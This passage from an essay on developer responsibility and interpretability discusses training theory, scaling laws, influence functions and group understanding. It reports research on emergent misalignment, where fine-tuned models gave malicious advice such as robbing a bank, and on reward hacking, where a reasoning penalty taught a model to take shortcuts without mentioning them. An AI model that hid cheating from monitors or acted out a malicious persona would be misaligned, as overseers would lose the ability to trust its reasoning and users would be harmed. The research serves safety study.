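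## Understanding the training process instead of the trained network

Mechanisms and reasons are both ways of explaining a finished model. But developers know much more about how they made a model than about the model itself. They chose its architecture, training data, objective and learning rule, and can write down most of these choices in a few pages. One proposal is therefore that developers can be responsible for a model because they understand how they trained it, even if they don't understand the trained network.

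Other industries already work somewhat like this. Manufacturers grow some vaccines in living cells and can't describe every molecule in a dose. They control the process closely instead, and they still have to answer for the product. The proposal also fits the idea of tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision. Drunk drivers can be to blame for a crash without knowing what alcohol does to brain cells, as long as they know that drinking makes people drive badly. Developers would similarly need to know which training choices make models behave badly.

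### A short recipe for a complicated network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can explain. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through their architecture, objective, learning rule and data. They recommend the same approach to neuroscientists, who could study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

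They argue that some knowledge is much harder to compress than other knowledge. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs do. A book of advice on Go can contain only a small number of rules, and the ones it leaves out still matter a great deal. Everyday facts, such as that clowns often carry balloons, are as hard to compress as a list of capital cities.

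Hendrycks and Hiscott later used a similar argument against mechanistic interpretability. Lillicrap and Kording are less pessimistic, since they allow that people may one day understand a trained image classifier. They also argue that the recipe is more useful than the weights alone, because someone who knows it can change it and train a different network. The weights alone are of little use beyond the original task.

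The recipe is short, however, because it leaves out the contents of the data, as Lillicrap and Kording concede. Someone who heard a description of every training image still wouldn't grasp what the images amounted to. Most of the information in a working network comes from the data. The same code could produce a language model from medical textbooks or from novels, so people who understand only the code know how the network learns but not what it has learned.

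### What a theory of training covers so far

With a better theory of training, developers might learn more about the network it produces. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They call it *learning mechanics*, because weights change during training somewhat as objects move under forces. They think training is hard to explain because it is complex, not because it is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step.

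One of their examples concerns the size of the training steps. Suppose that w is a weight's distance from its best value, and that the loss forms a simple valley around that value. A step of gradient descent replaces w with

(1 − ηs)w

where η is the step size and s measures how sharply the valley curves. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5. The weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other but soon settles. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and the weight ends up further away every time. The boundary between the two outcomes is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near it. They have a good explanation of why it stops there, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

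Other results already help engineers, who can find a good step size for a small model and reuse it for a much larger one if they scale the network correctly. Simon and colleagues also report that image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If so, some outcomes of training depend mostly on the data rather than the details of the network.

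Simon and colleagues write that "our understanding remains primitive" and that engineers still discover most training methods by trial and error. They have no theory of what natural data is like and no agreed mathematical definition of a feature, and they expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time. They want a theory that accurately predicts averages, and they don't expect it to describe everything.

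They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They add a third level, the psychology of models, which covers capabilities, personality and goals. A theory of training could test the assumptions built into sparse autoencoders and explain why circuits form. Interpretability gives theorists phenomena to explain, such as the circles that networks use for modular addition.

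But Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Whether a sentence is a threat depends on what it means to its reader. Developers who want to foresee threats therefore need some way to connect training with behavior.

### Scaling laws

The best-established connection is between the size of a model and its loss. Researchers have found that the loss follows a power law:

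L = (c / N)^α

Here L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of weights, and c and α are constants that researchers estimate by training smaller models. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computing power. If α is 0.08, a model with ten times as many weights has about 17% lower loss. Before starting an expensive training run, developers can use these laws to decide how to allocate their computing power. But according to Simon and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably predict α from the data and the architecture.

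The formula predicts a model's average loss, not how it will behave. A model has to learn how blackmailers write in order to predict the next line of a blackmail letter, but that doesn't determine whether it will blackmail anyone. Two models could have the same loss even though only one is safe. Developers also train a model further after it has learned to predict text, which can greatly change its behavior.

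Some researchers are now trying to predict how models will behave as well. On December 3, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. Developers who know what makes a bad trait spread may be able to remove the cause.

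*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from the training data whether a model will become misaligned. The dataset explained 33% of the variation in whether a kind of misbehavior appeared, the model explained 19%, and the kind of misbehavior explained 8%. The remaining 40% depended on the combination of model and dataset, although some of it may be chance, because it includes everything the other factors left unexplained. Even so, developers who know that a dataset harmed one model can't assume that it will harm another in the same way.

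### Influence functions

Developers can also start from something a model did and ask which training examples contributed to it. An *influence function* estimates how an output would change if they removed one example and trained the model again:

Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ

In this formula, f is the output of interest, such as the score that Herbert's hiring system gave April, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how the loss on the removed example changes with each weight. H is a table of the curvature of the average loss, and multiplying ∇ℓ by the inverse of H gives the direction the weights would shift without the example. The gradient ∇f then converts that shift into a change in the output.

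Suppose a model with a single weight is trained on 1, 2 and 6, with half the squared error as its loss. It learns to output their average, 3. For the example 6, ∇ℓ is 3 − 6 = −3, and both H and ∇f are 1. The formula predicts that without the 6, the output would fall by 1, to 2. It would actually fall to 1.5. The estimate is poor because removing one of three examples is a large change. With a thousand examples, the estimated change would be off by only about 0.1%.

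Large models create other difficulties. A model with a billion weights has a curvature table with a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate the table. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss, which is rarely true of a large network. A behavior may also come from thousands of documents, none of which matters much by itself.

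Still, influence functions can provide a kind of grounds that a circuit does not. If the system's developers found that one recruiter's past decisions had lowered April's score, they could investigate those decisions and stop using them. But this finding explains an output the model has already produced, and it doesn't let them predict what the model will do in a new situation.

### How structures form

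A third approach is to watch a network change during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that a researcher discovered *grokking*, one of the strangest of these changes, after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation. Grokking is a sudden jump in performance on new questions, which Nanda and colleagues later studied in their adding network. The network usually becomes simpler during grokking.

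Theory can explain sudden learning in simple cases. A deep linear network has several layers but can only multiply and add. Under certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights, a two-layer network of this kind learns each pattern in the data separately, according to the equation

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where a is how strongly the network has learned the pattern, s is how strong the pattern is in the data, and t is training time. While a is tiny, it grows slowly. It then grows much faster before leveling off at s. If a starts at 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 at time 1.04, but a pattern of strength 1 takes until 3.45. Anyone who knows the strengths can predict the order in which the network will learn the patterns, and when.

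Nobody has such a list of strengths for the text that language models learn from. The patterns in the equation are also only correlations between inputs and outputs, and a trait like honesty is much harder to define. Researchers can still observe how structures develop in real models, as Cammarata did with neurons that spread from one topic to related ones, but they mostly explain these changes afterward.

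### Training on insecure code

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code and answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the rate of harmful behavior on unrelated prompts at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the answers contained secure code, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

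Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the fine-tuning recipe was short and easy to understand, but knowing it did not let people predict its effect.

OpenAI researchers soon found that the effect extended beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to remove from a dataset. Rewarding a model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning also caused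 misalignment.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active and tested whether strengthening each one made the original model misbehave. This narrowed the set to ten. The most influential was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

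Their explanation resembles the later persona selection model. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character that the language model learned from its original training text, and so also strengthens that character's other habits.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model initially puts the odds that it is playing a malicious character at 1 to 99. A malicious character writes insecure code half the time, and a helpful one does so 5% of the time, by mistake. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by ten, so the probability of the malicious character rises from 1% to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would write it, and the odds would stay the same. Real training adjusts weights instead of calculating odds, but the calculation shows why the reason for writing bad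 code could matter more than the code itself.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such characters. They found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

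These findings change the description of what the developers did. Like the person who electrocuted a neighbor by turning on a light, people who fine-tuned a model on insecure code before 2025 couldn't have known that they were also strengthening a malicious character. Ordinary testing revealed the misbehavior, and some models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. But the strongest evidence that a malicious character explained the misbehavior came from features inside the model. Understanding training can therefore depend on mechanistic interpretability, so the proposal doesn't entirely avoid the need for it.

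Examining a model's internal features can also give an earlier warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Their tests began to detect misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The researchers then almost eliminated the misalignment in one model by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code.

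Developers might even be able to learn where to look before a model becomes misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant part of a model's representations before fine-tuning made it misaligned. If so, a careful developer could check in advance for a problem that would otherwise be a surprise, although the researchers already knew what kind of problem they were looking for.

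Removing malicious examples from the data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Position* (2026) found misaligned answers after fine-tuning on harmless data about preferences. The rates were 5.9% for aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for a taste for toilet humor, similar to the 4% another team found with insecure code. These rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behavior.

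### Google's accidental penalty

Google's case is different because researchers had predicted the effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

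During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted words associated with shortcuts would have thought the model was improving, because it used those words 61% less often. If the signs tracked the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

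Simple arithmetic is enough to see why this might happen. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the most points. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, because it often fails. If the developers subtract 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a shortcut that the model mentions earns 0.5, but a silent one still earns 1. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it lowers the score only for shortcuts the model mentions.

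Researchers had warned developers about this. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had presented written reasoning as a promising way to catch models that cheat, but this works only if training doesn't teach models to leave cheating out of their reasoning. Google also had good evidence of the cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Although there were only two runs, comparing them explained the change without anyone having to examine a circuit.

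In this case, understanding the training process would have been enough to foresee the kind of harm. But the people who ran the training didn't know that the penalty covered the reasoning. The proposal depends on developers knowing what is in their own training process. They may not, because a frontier model's training process includes a great deal of code, many scoring systems and more data than anyone can read.

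A common training setting can also have unexpected effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce, with open models, an experiment in which learning to cheat led to broader misalignment. In some runs, the researchers penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting point. With this penalty, the model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described solving the problem properly. Because the penalty was not aimed at what the model wrote about cheating, someone who read a description of the training process would probably not have expected this result.

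### What designers can answer for

Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on carelessly collected code in 2024, before anyone knew about emergent misalignment. The model wrote insecure programs for some customers and advised another to rob a bank.

The company is to blame for the insecure programs. Models were known to imitate their training data, so the company could foresee this risk from the data without understanding the network.

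The advice about the bank is harder to judge, because nobody could have predicted it from the recipe. But the company did know that fine-tuning changes a model in ways that nobody fully understands. If it released the model without testing it on anything except code, it took a risk with its customers that it could easily have avoided. If a model gives malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions, asking it ten of them has an 89% chance of producing at least one malicious answer. The company's ignorance would then be culpable, like that of someone who never reads a report on their desk.

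It would be unfair, however, to blame developers for everything that later goes wrong just because they had heard the very general warning that training can have surprising effects. But having heard it, they have a duty to look for surprises and limit the damage. How much they must do depends on the stakes and on their experience. If 2 of a developer's last 20 changes to its training had serious unexpected effects, it should expect roughly a 10% chance that the next change will too, even if it can't predict what the effect will be. That risk may be acceptable for a model that suggests recipes, but not for one that can attack computer networks. A developer that tested widely, released the model gradually and still missed a rare effect may be blameless, although on Kiener's view it would still owe an answer to anyone harmed.

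Developers can hardly ever use what they know about training to foresee a *particular* outcome, such as an AI system advising a specific customer to rob a bank. This matters only under a strict standard like that of Baum and colleagues, and understanding the training process will almost never meet such a standard.

The known kinds of risk change as researchers learn more. By late 2026, emergent misalignment was no longer a surprise. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. A company whose fine-tuning causes this today can't claim that the risk was unknown. The same goes for a developer that deliberately penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning. If the penalty is accidental, as it was at Google, any blame would depend on whether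 the developer took reasonable care to check its code.

### When the same recipe gives different models

A critic can object that someone could understand the training recipe completely and still not understand the model. The same recipe can produce models that behave differently, because training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. If one run produces a safe model and another a dangerous one, the difference can't come from the recipe.

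The evidence is mixed. Simon and colleagues report that networks with different random starting weights often develop similar internal representations, and that larger and better models are more alike, but that the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it. Models that are similar on average can still differ in a rare behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used only one random starting point for each combination of model and data, so it can't settle how much of the variation in misalignment is due to chance.

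Developers could record the random choices and, at least in principle, repeat a run exactly, so the full recipe would always produce the same model. This answers the objection only technically, because a list of random starting numbers doesn't help anyone foresee what the model will do.

A better reply is that developers can learn how *often* a recipe gives bad results. If they know that one run in ten produces a dangerous model, they are responsible for taking that chance. But they would need many runs to find out. If a recipe fails one time in ten, five test runs will all go well 59% of the time. Developers would need 29 successful runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten. They can do this with small models, but nobody can afford to train a frontier model 29 times, and small models may not show the same problem.

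Vaccine manufacturers have a similar difficulty, because living cells don't always behave the same way. They keep the process as constant as they can and test each batch before they sell it. AI developers change their training process with almost every model, so they have even more reason to test each model they plan to release. What they know about training can help them choose the tests. For example, emergent misalignment is a reason to ask a model fine-tuned only on code what it would do if it ruled the world.

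## Whose understanding counts

A full account of a trained network could fill a library, even though the training recipe can fit on a few pages. The fifth premise of the argument is that some human actually holds the knowledge in such an account. The tracing condition requires only that at least one person understand the system, but it may be impossible for anyone to understand a frontier model that fully.

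### The length of a complete account

If AI agents described every neuron in a model with ten million neurons, a person reading one description a minute would need about 167,000 hours to read them all, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours each. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the small model with the "John" neuron, has 458,752 neurons, and reading their descriptions at the same rate would take almost four working years.

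A hundred readers could get through the ten million descriptions in ten months, but much of what a model does depends on how its neurons act together. Ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs. If the readers divide the neurons at random, the same person will have read about both neurons in only about 1% of those pairs. In most pairs, the two neurons have little to do with each other, but nobody knows in advance which pairs matter. In Herbert's hiring system, one reader might know about the neuron for career gaps and another about the neuron for women's names, and neither would have reason to suspect discrimination.

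According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person at a particular time if that person, given the kind of being they are, cannot know all its relevant elements. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, adds that the person who decides must be able to survey the steps in time. A model could therefore have a complete and accurate description and still be opaque to an executive who must decide next week whether to release it. But the executive may not need to read most of the description, because only the relevant elements count.

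### Having a record and grasping it

People can have access to accurate information about an AI system without understanding the system. Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, gives three minimal requirements for understanding something. A person must have a representation of it and of the reasons that support it, the representation must be accurate, and the person must *grasp* how the reasons support it. A database of neuron descriptions could help people meet the first two requirements, but they would still have to meet the third themselves.

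Philosophers disagree about what grasping is. Boyd describes a view on which it consists of abilities listed by Alison Hills, such as following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

Suppose Herbert reads in a report that the hiring system lowers women's scores for career gaps but not men's. He could memorize that sentence without grasping it. If he grasps it, he can work out that a woman who spent two years caring for a parent will probably score lower than a man who did the same. He can also see that deleting applicants' names might not help, because the system could infer their gender from something else.

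His company could test this by giving him ten pairs of new applications and asking which one in each pair the system ranked higher. Someone who guessed would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The company should also give the test to colleagues who haven't read the report, in case the answers are obvious without it. If Herbert does much better than they do, he has learned something useful from the report, even if he has never read a description of a neuron.

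### What makes a summary trustworthy

Herbert's report is a summary, and summarizing is the simplest way to deal with the problem of size. One person can understand a short account and look up the details when a question comes up. This works only if the summary is accurate and leaves out nothing that would change the answer.

Accuracy is easier to check. If researchers test 300 randomly chosen descriptions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. If there are ten million descriptions, up to about 100,000 could still be wrong.

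Checking each sentence of a summary against the full record can't reveal what the summary omits. Researchers would also have to sample entries from the record and ask whether they would surprise someone who had read only the summary. Sampling is still likely to miss anything rare. If 100 of the ten million neurons belong to a dangerous mechanism, a random sample of 300 has only about a 0.3% chance of including one of them. For a summary to be trustworthy, critics who don't gain from the model's release should therefore also search the record for evidence that the summary is wrong or misleading.

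### When a team holds the pieces

Scientists have long relied on knowledge that no single person could acquire. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived particles. Building the equipment and collecting the data took about 100 person-years. One of the five groups that analyzed the data then spent about 60 more person-years on roughly a third of it. The authors had different specialties, and many authors of such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

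Hardwig reduces this kind of cooperation to a chain of five people, which could look like this at Herbert's company:

- An interpretability researcher knows that certain neurons detect historically Black colleges.
- A recruiter who has followed many careers knows that graduates of these colleges do the job as well as anyone else.
- An engineer takes the researcher's word about the neurons and has measured that they lower applicants' scores.
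- An auditor takes the engineer's and the recruiter's word, and concludes that the system discriminates.
- Herbert takes the auditor's word.

None of them has all the evidence. Hardwig thinks this leaves us two options. We can say that the auditor and Herbert know "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or we can say that only the group knows, so its members may say "we know" but not "I know".

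For many questions of blame, it doesn't matter which option is right. If Herbert has good reason to trust the auditor's warning, he has a true belief that the system discriminates. The epistemic condition requires little more than that, so he can't excuse himself by saying that he never saw the neurons.

The tracing condition requires understanding, which is harder to get from someone else. Hardwig wonders whether people who trust an eminent physicist could know that a quark is a fundamental particle without knowing what a quark is. An executive who is told that "the toxic persona feature is elevated" could be in the same position. The executive could repeat this but would have no idea what to expect from the model.

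Perhaps a group can understand something that none of its members do. Boyd compares two garages with equally skilled specialists in engines, brakes and alignment. The specialists in the first garage trust one another and work together, while those in the second work separately and keep rechecking one another's work. If a car's brakes and alignment together cause a noise, both garages may fix it, but only the first can explain the cause. Boyd concludes that the first garage understands how to fix cars, because it holds the necessary reasons and its members knowingly rely on one another to reach a shared goal.

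Rechecking colleagues' work is a strength when a mistake could be dangerous, because colleagues who always trust one another can pass on an error unchecked. *Group Understanding* makes rechecking look like a weakness. Some philosophers reject group understanding altogether. *Do Scientific Communities Understand* defends fictionalism, which treats talk of a community's understanding as a useful fiction.

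Even if Boyd is right, a group does not meet a condition that requires "at least one human". Ratti points out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their conditions for systems that many people help to build and run, and takes the conditions to be satisfied if *some* of these people meet them. On this reading, most engineers don't need to understand the whole system, but at least one person still does.

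An example shows why we should insist on this. Suppose three board members are discussing a test of a model's hacking skills. The first believes that the model will attack any system it thinks is simulated, but that the test environment is offline. The second believes that the environment is online, but that the model is harmless. The third correctly believes that the model will attack and that the environment is online. A majority accepts each fact, but only the third member sees the danger. Boyd raises the same problem, familiar from Philip Pettit's work, against the view that a group understands whatever most of its members understand.

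A team can therefore satisfy the tracing condition if someone on it can combine what the members know. The auditor at Herbert's company has almost none of the original evidence but has a technical understanding of the system, because they can say what it does to which applicants and what would probably happen if the company changed it. The auditor must also understand why the result is unjust, because the condition requires technical and moral understanding in the same person. If nobody has the job of combining the team's knowledge, the company's leaders may be to blame for the resulting ignorance.

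### Explanations written by AI

AI will write many of the explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of neurons because people could not inspect large networks by hand. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys the many methods that followed. According to Barez and colleagues, newer AI agents also choose their own tools. Herbert's company could ask such an agent whether the hiring system represents applicants' gender, and the agent could train a probe on the system's activations to find out.

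Hardwig's chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. If an AI agent ran the experiments and wrote the report, that someone may not be a person. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI applications challenge the usual view that scientific knowledge relies on networks of trust. A human researcher who fabricates a result can lose their career, but an agent can't be blamed, so relying on its word could add a second responsibility gap to the first.

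People can test the agent's claims themselves, however. If it reports that a neuron detects Colorado, they can write new passages, predict which ones will activate the neuron, and run the model to check. Tigges and colleagues compared their AI judge's predictions with the neurons' real activations, so the judge could not score well just by agreeing with the agents that wrote the descriptions.

Intervention can reveal what this test misses. If someone switched off the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined and saw "John" become less likely, they would learn that the neuron's automated description was incomplete.

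Agents are weakest at testing of this kind. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) asked agents to explain circuits that researchers had already located. The stronger models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to validate them, because their test plans were incomplete or their code didn't run properly. The study recommends rejecting even plausible explanations until a causal test succeeds, and keeping failed experiments visible to human reviewers. Readers should therefore be suspicious of an agent's report that contains only successes.

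A good match with human experts is weaker evidence than it seems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system's explanations of six published circuits with those of experts, and the system appeared competitive. But it may have memorized the published explanations or made informed guesses, and the experts' explanations could themselves be subjective or incomplete. The paper proposes a test that needs no expert answer, based on whether parts of a model are functionally interchangeable. Roughly, if two parts do the same job, swapping them should not change much.

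Using a second AI system to check the first helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 500,000 of the ten million descriptions are false, and each of two checkers misses 10% of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, about 5,000 false descriptions get past both. If the checkers are copies of one model and miss the same ones, 50,000 get past. Barez and colleagues think it should be hard for a model to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with varied tools. But such an agent would itself be a powerful model that people don't fully understand. To avoid an endless series of models checking models, people must compare the agent's claims with something they can measure directly.

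These tests show whether an explanation is true, but a company could run them on all ten million descriptions without anyone understanding the model better. A person who accepts the final report understands the system only if they can use the report as Herbert used his, to predict new cases and say what would change the result. Otherwise they are trusting another model, perhaps with good reason. Such trust can be enough for foresight, just as a pilot can rely on an altimeter without knowing how it works.

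When the explaining model is wrong, the people who relied on its report are at fault if a reasonable check would have exposed the mistake. The model's confident tone is not enough to excuse them.

### Those who know and those who decide

Suppose one researcher understands a model perfectly, but the company releases it without consulting them. The company satisfies the tracing condition as worded, because at least one human has a proper understanding, but that understanding has no influence on what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven probably didn't intend this, since one of their main examples concerns what a general should know before sending out a weapon. A better condition would require that someone who understands the model also has the authority to act on that understanding.

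Whose understanding counts depends on what human control is for. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023) argues that people who call for such control often don't state its purpose, which they have to do before they can decide how to organize it. If the purpose is safety, the person who can stop the system needs to recognize trouble in time. If it is responsibility, the person who approves the system's use needs to know the risks. If it is dignity, the people the system affects need an answer they can understand and dispute.

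Interpretability researchers usually know the most about how a model works, but executives decide whether to release the model, and they depend on what others tell them. If each person passes on an important caveat nine times out of ten, it gets through four handovers only 66% of the time. Researchers can reduce this loss by speaking directly to whoever makes the decision, and by describing what the model might do rather than which features are active.

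Hardwig argues that laypeople should normally defer to experts, because their own judgment would be worse. This advice doesn't help when the experts disagree, as they do about how much the new work on neurons shows. A layperson then has to suspend judgment or choose without a good reason. An executive in this position can still postpone the release or limit what the model can do. Executives also decide how many researchers to hire and what to let them investigate, so they are partly responsible for how much they themselves know.

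A developer could bring the people who understand its models together with the people who make decisions about them by buying an interpretability company. According to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. But it would be hard for Goodfire to remain one of OpenAI's outside assessors after such a purchase.

Companies that deploy a model and the developer that built it know different things. Herbert's company knows which posts it is filling and who applies for them, while the developer knows how the system was trained and where it failed in tests. Either could reasonably believe the system was safe to use if it had only its own information. The developer therefore has to tell its customers about the system's limits, and they have to report what goes wrong. How much a company should find out for itself depends on its means, since a bank can pay for an audit that a small shop can't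 afford.

Ordinary users can't be expected to study a network, and most couldn't examine a commercial model's weights even if they tried. They need to know what the system is for and when not to rely on it, just as someone who buys a candle needs to know not to leave it burning near the curtains. Users like Herbert, who make decisions about other people, need to know more.

April makes no decision about the system, but she may know something everyone else has missed, such as what she was doing during the gap in her career. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) connect human control with epistemic justice, the fair treatment of people as sources of knowledge. A recruiter who believes the system's score without listening to April's explanation treats her unfairly in this sense and loses a chance to discover the error.

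Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that since the eighteenth century governments have managed the opacity of processes that no single person can follow, using trained specialists and institutions that monitor and audit. It also warns that bureaucracies create opacity of their own. A developer with five layers of safety reviewers could have the same problem if each layer assumed that another had looked at the activations.

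Auditing AI models is difficult because outsiders usually can't examine the weights of the most capable ones. Hardwig thinks a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. These faults matter less among experts, who can test one another's claims and will discover the deception. Experts can do this with open models, as when inneratom-ai reran part of Goodfire's pruning study and corrected its figures. But when a developer investigates its own closed model, outside experts are in much the same position as laypeople. They can ask whether the developer has a motive to mislead them, but to find out whether its explanation is right, they need enough access to repeat its experiments and try some of their own.
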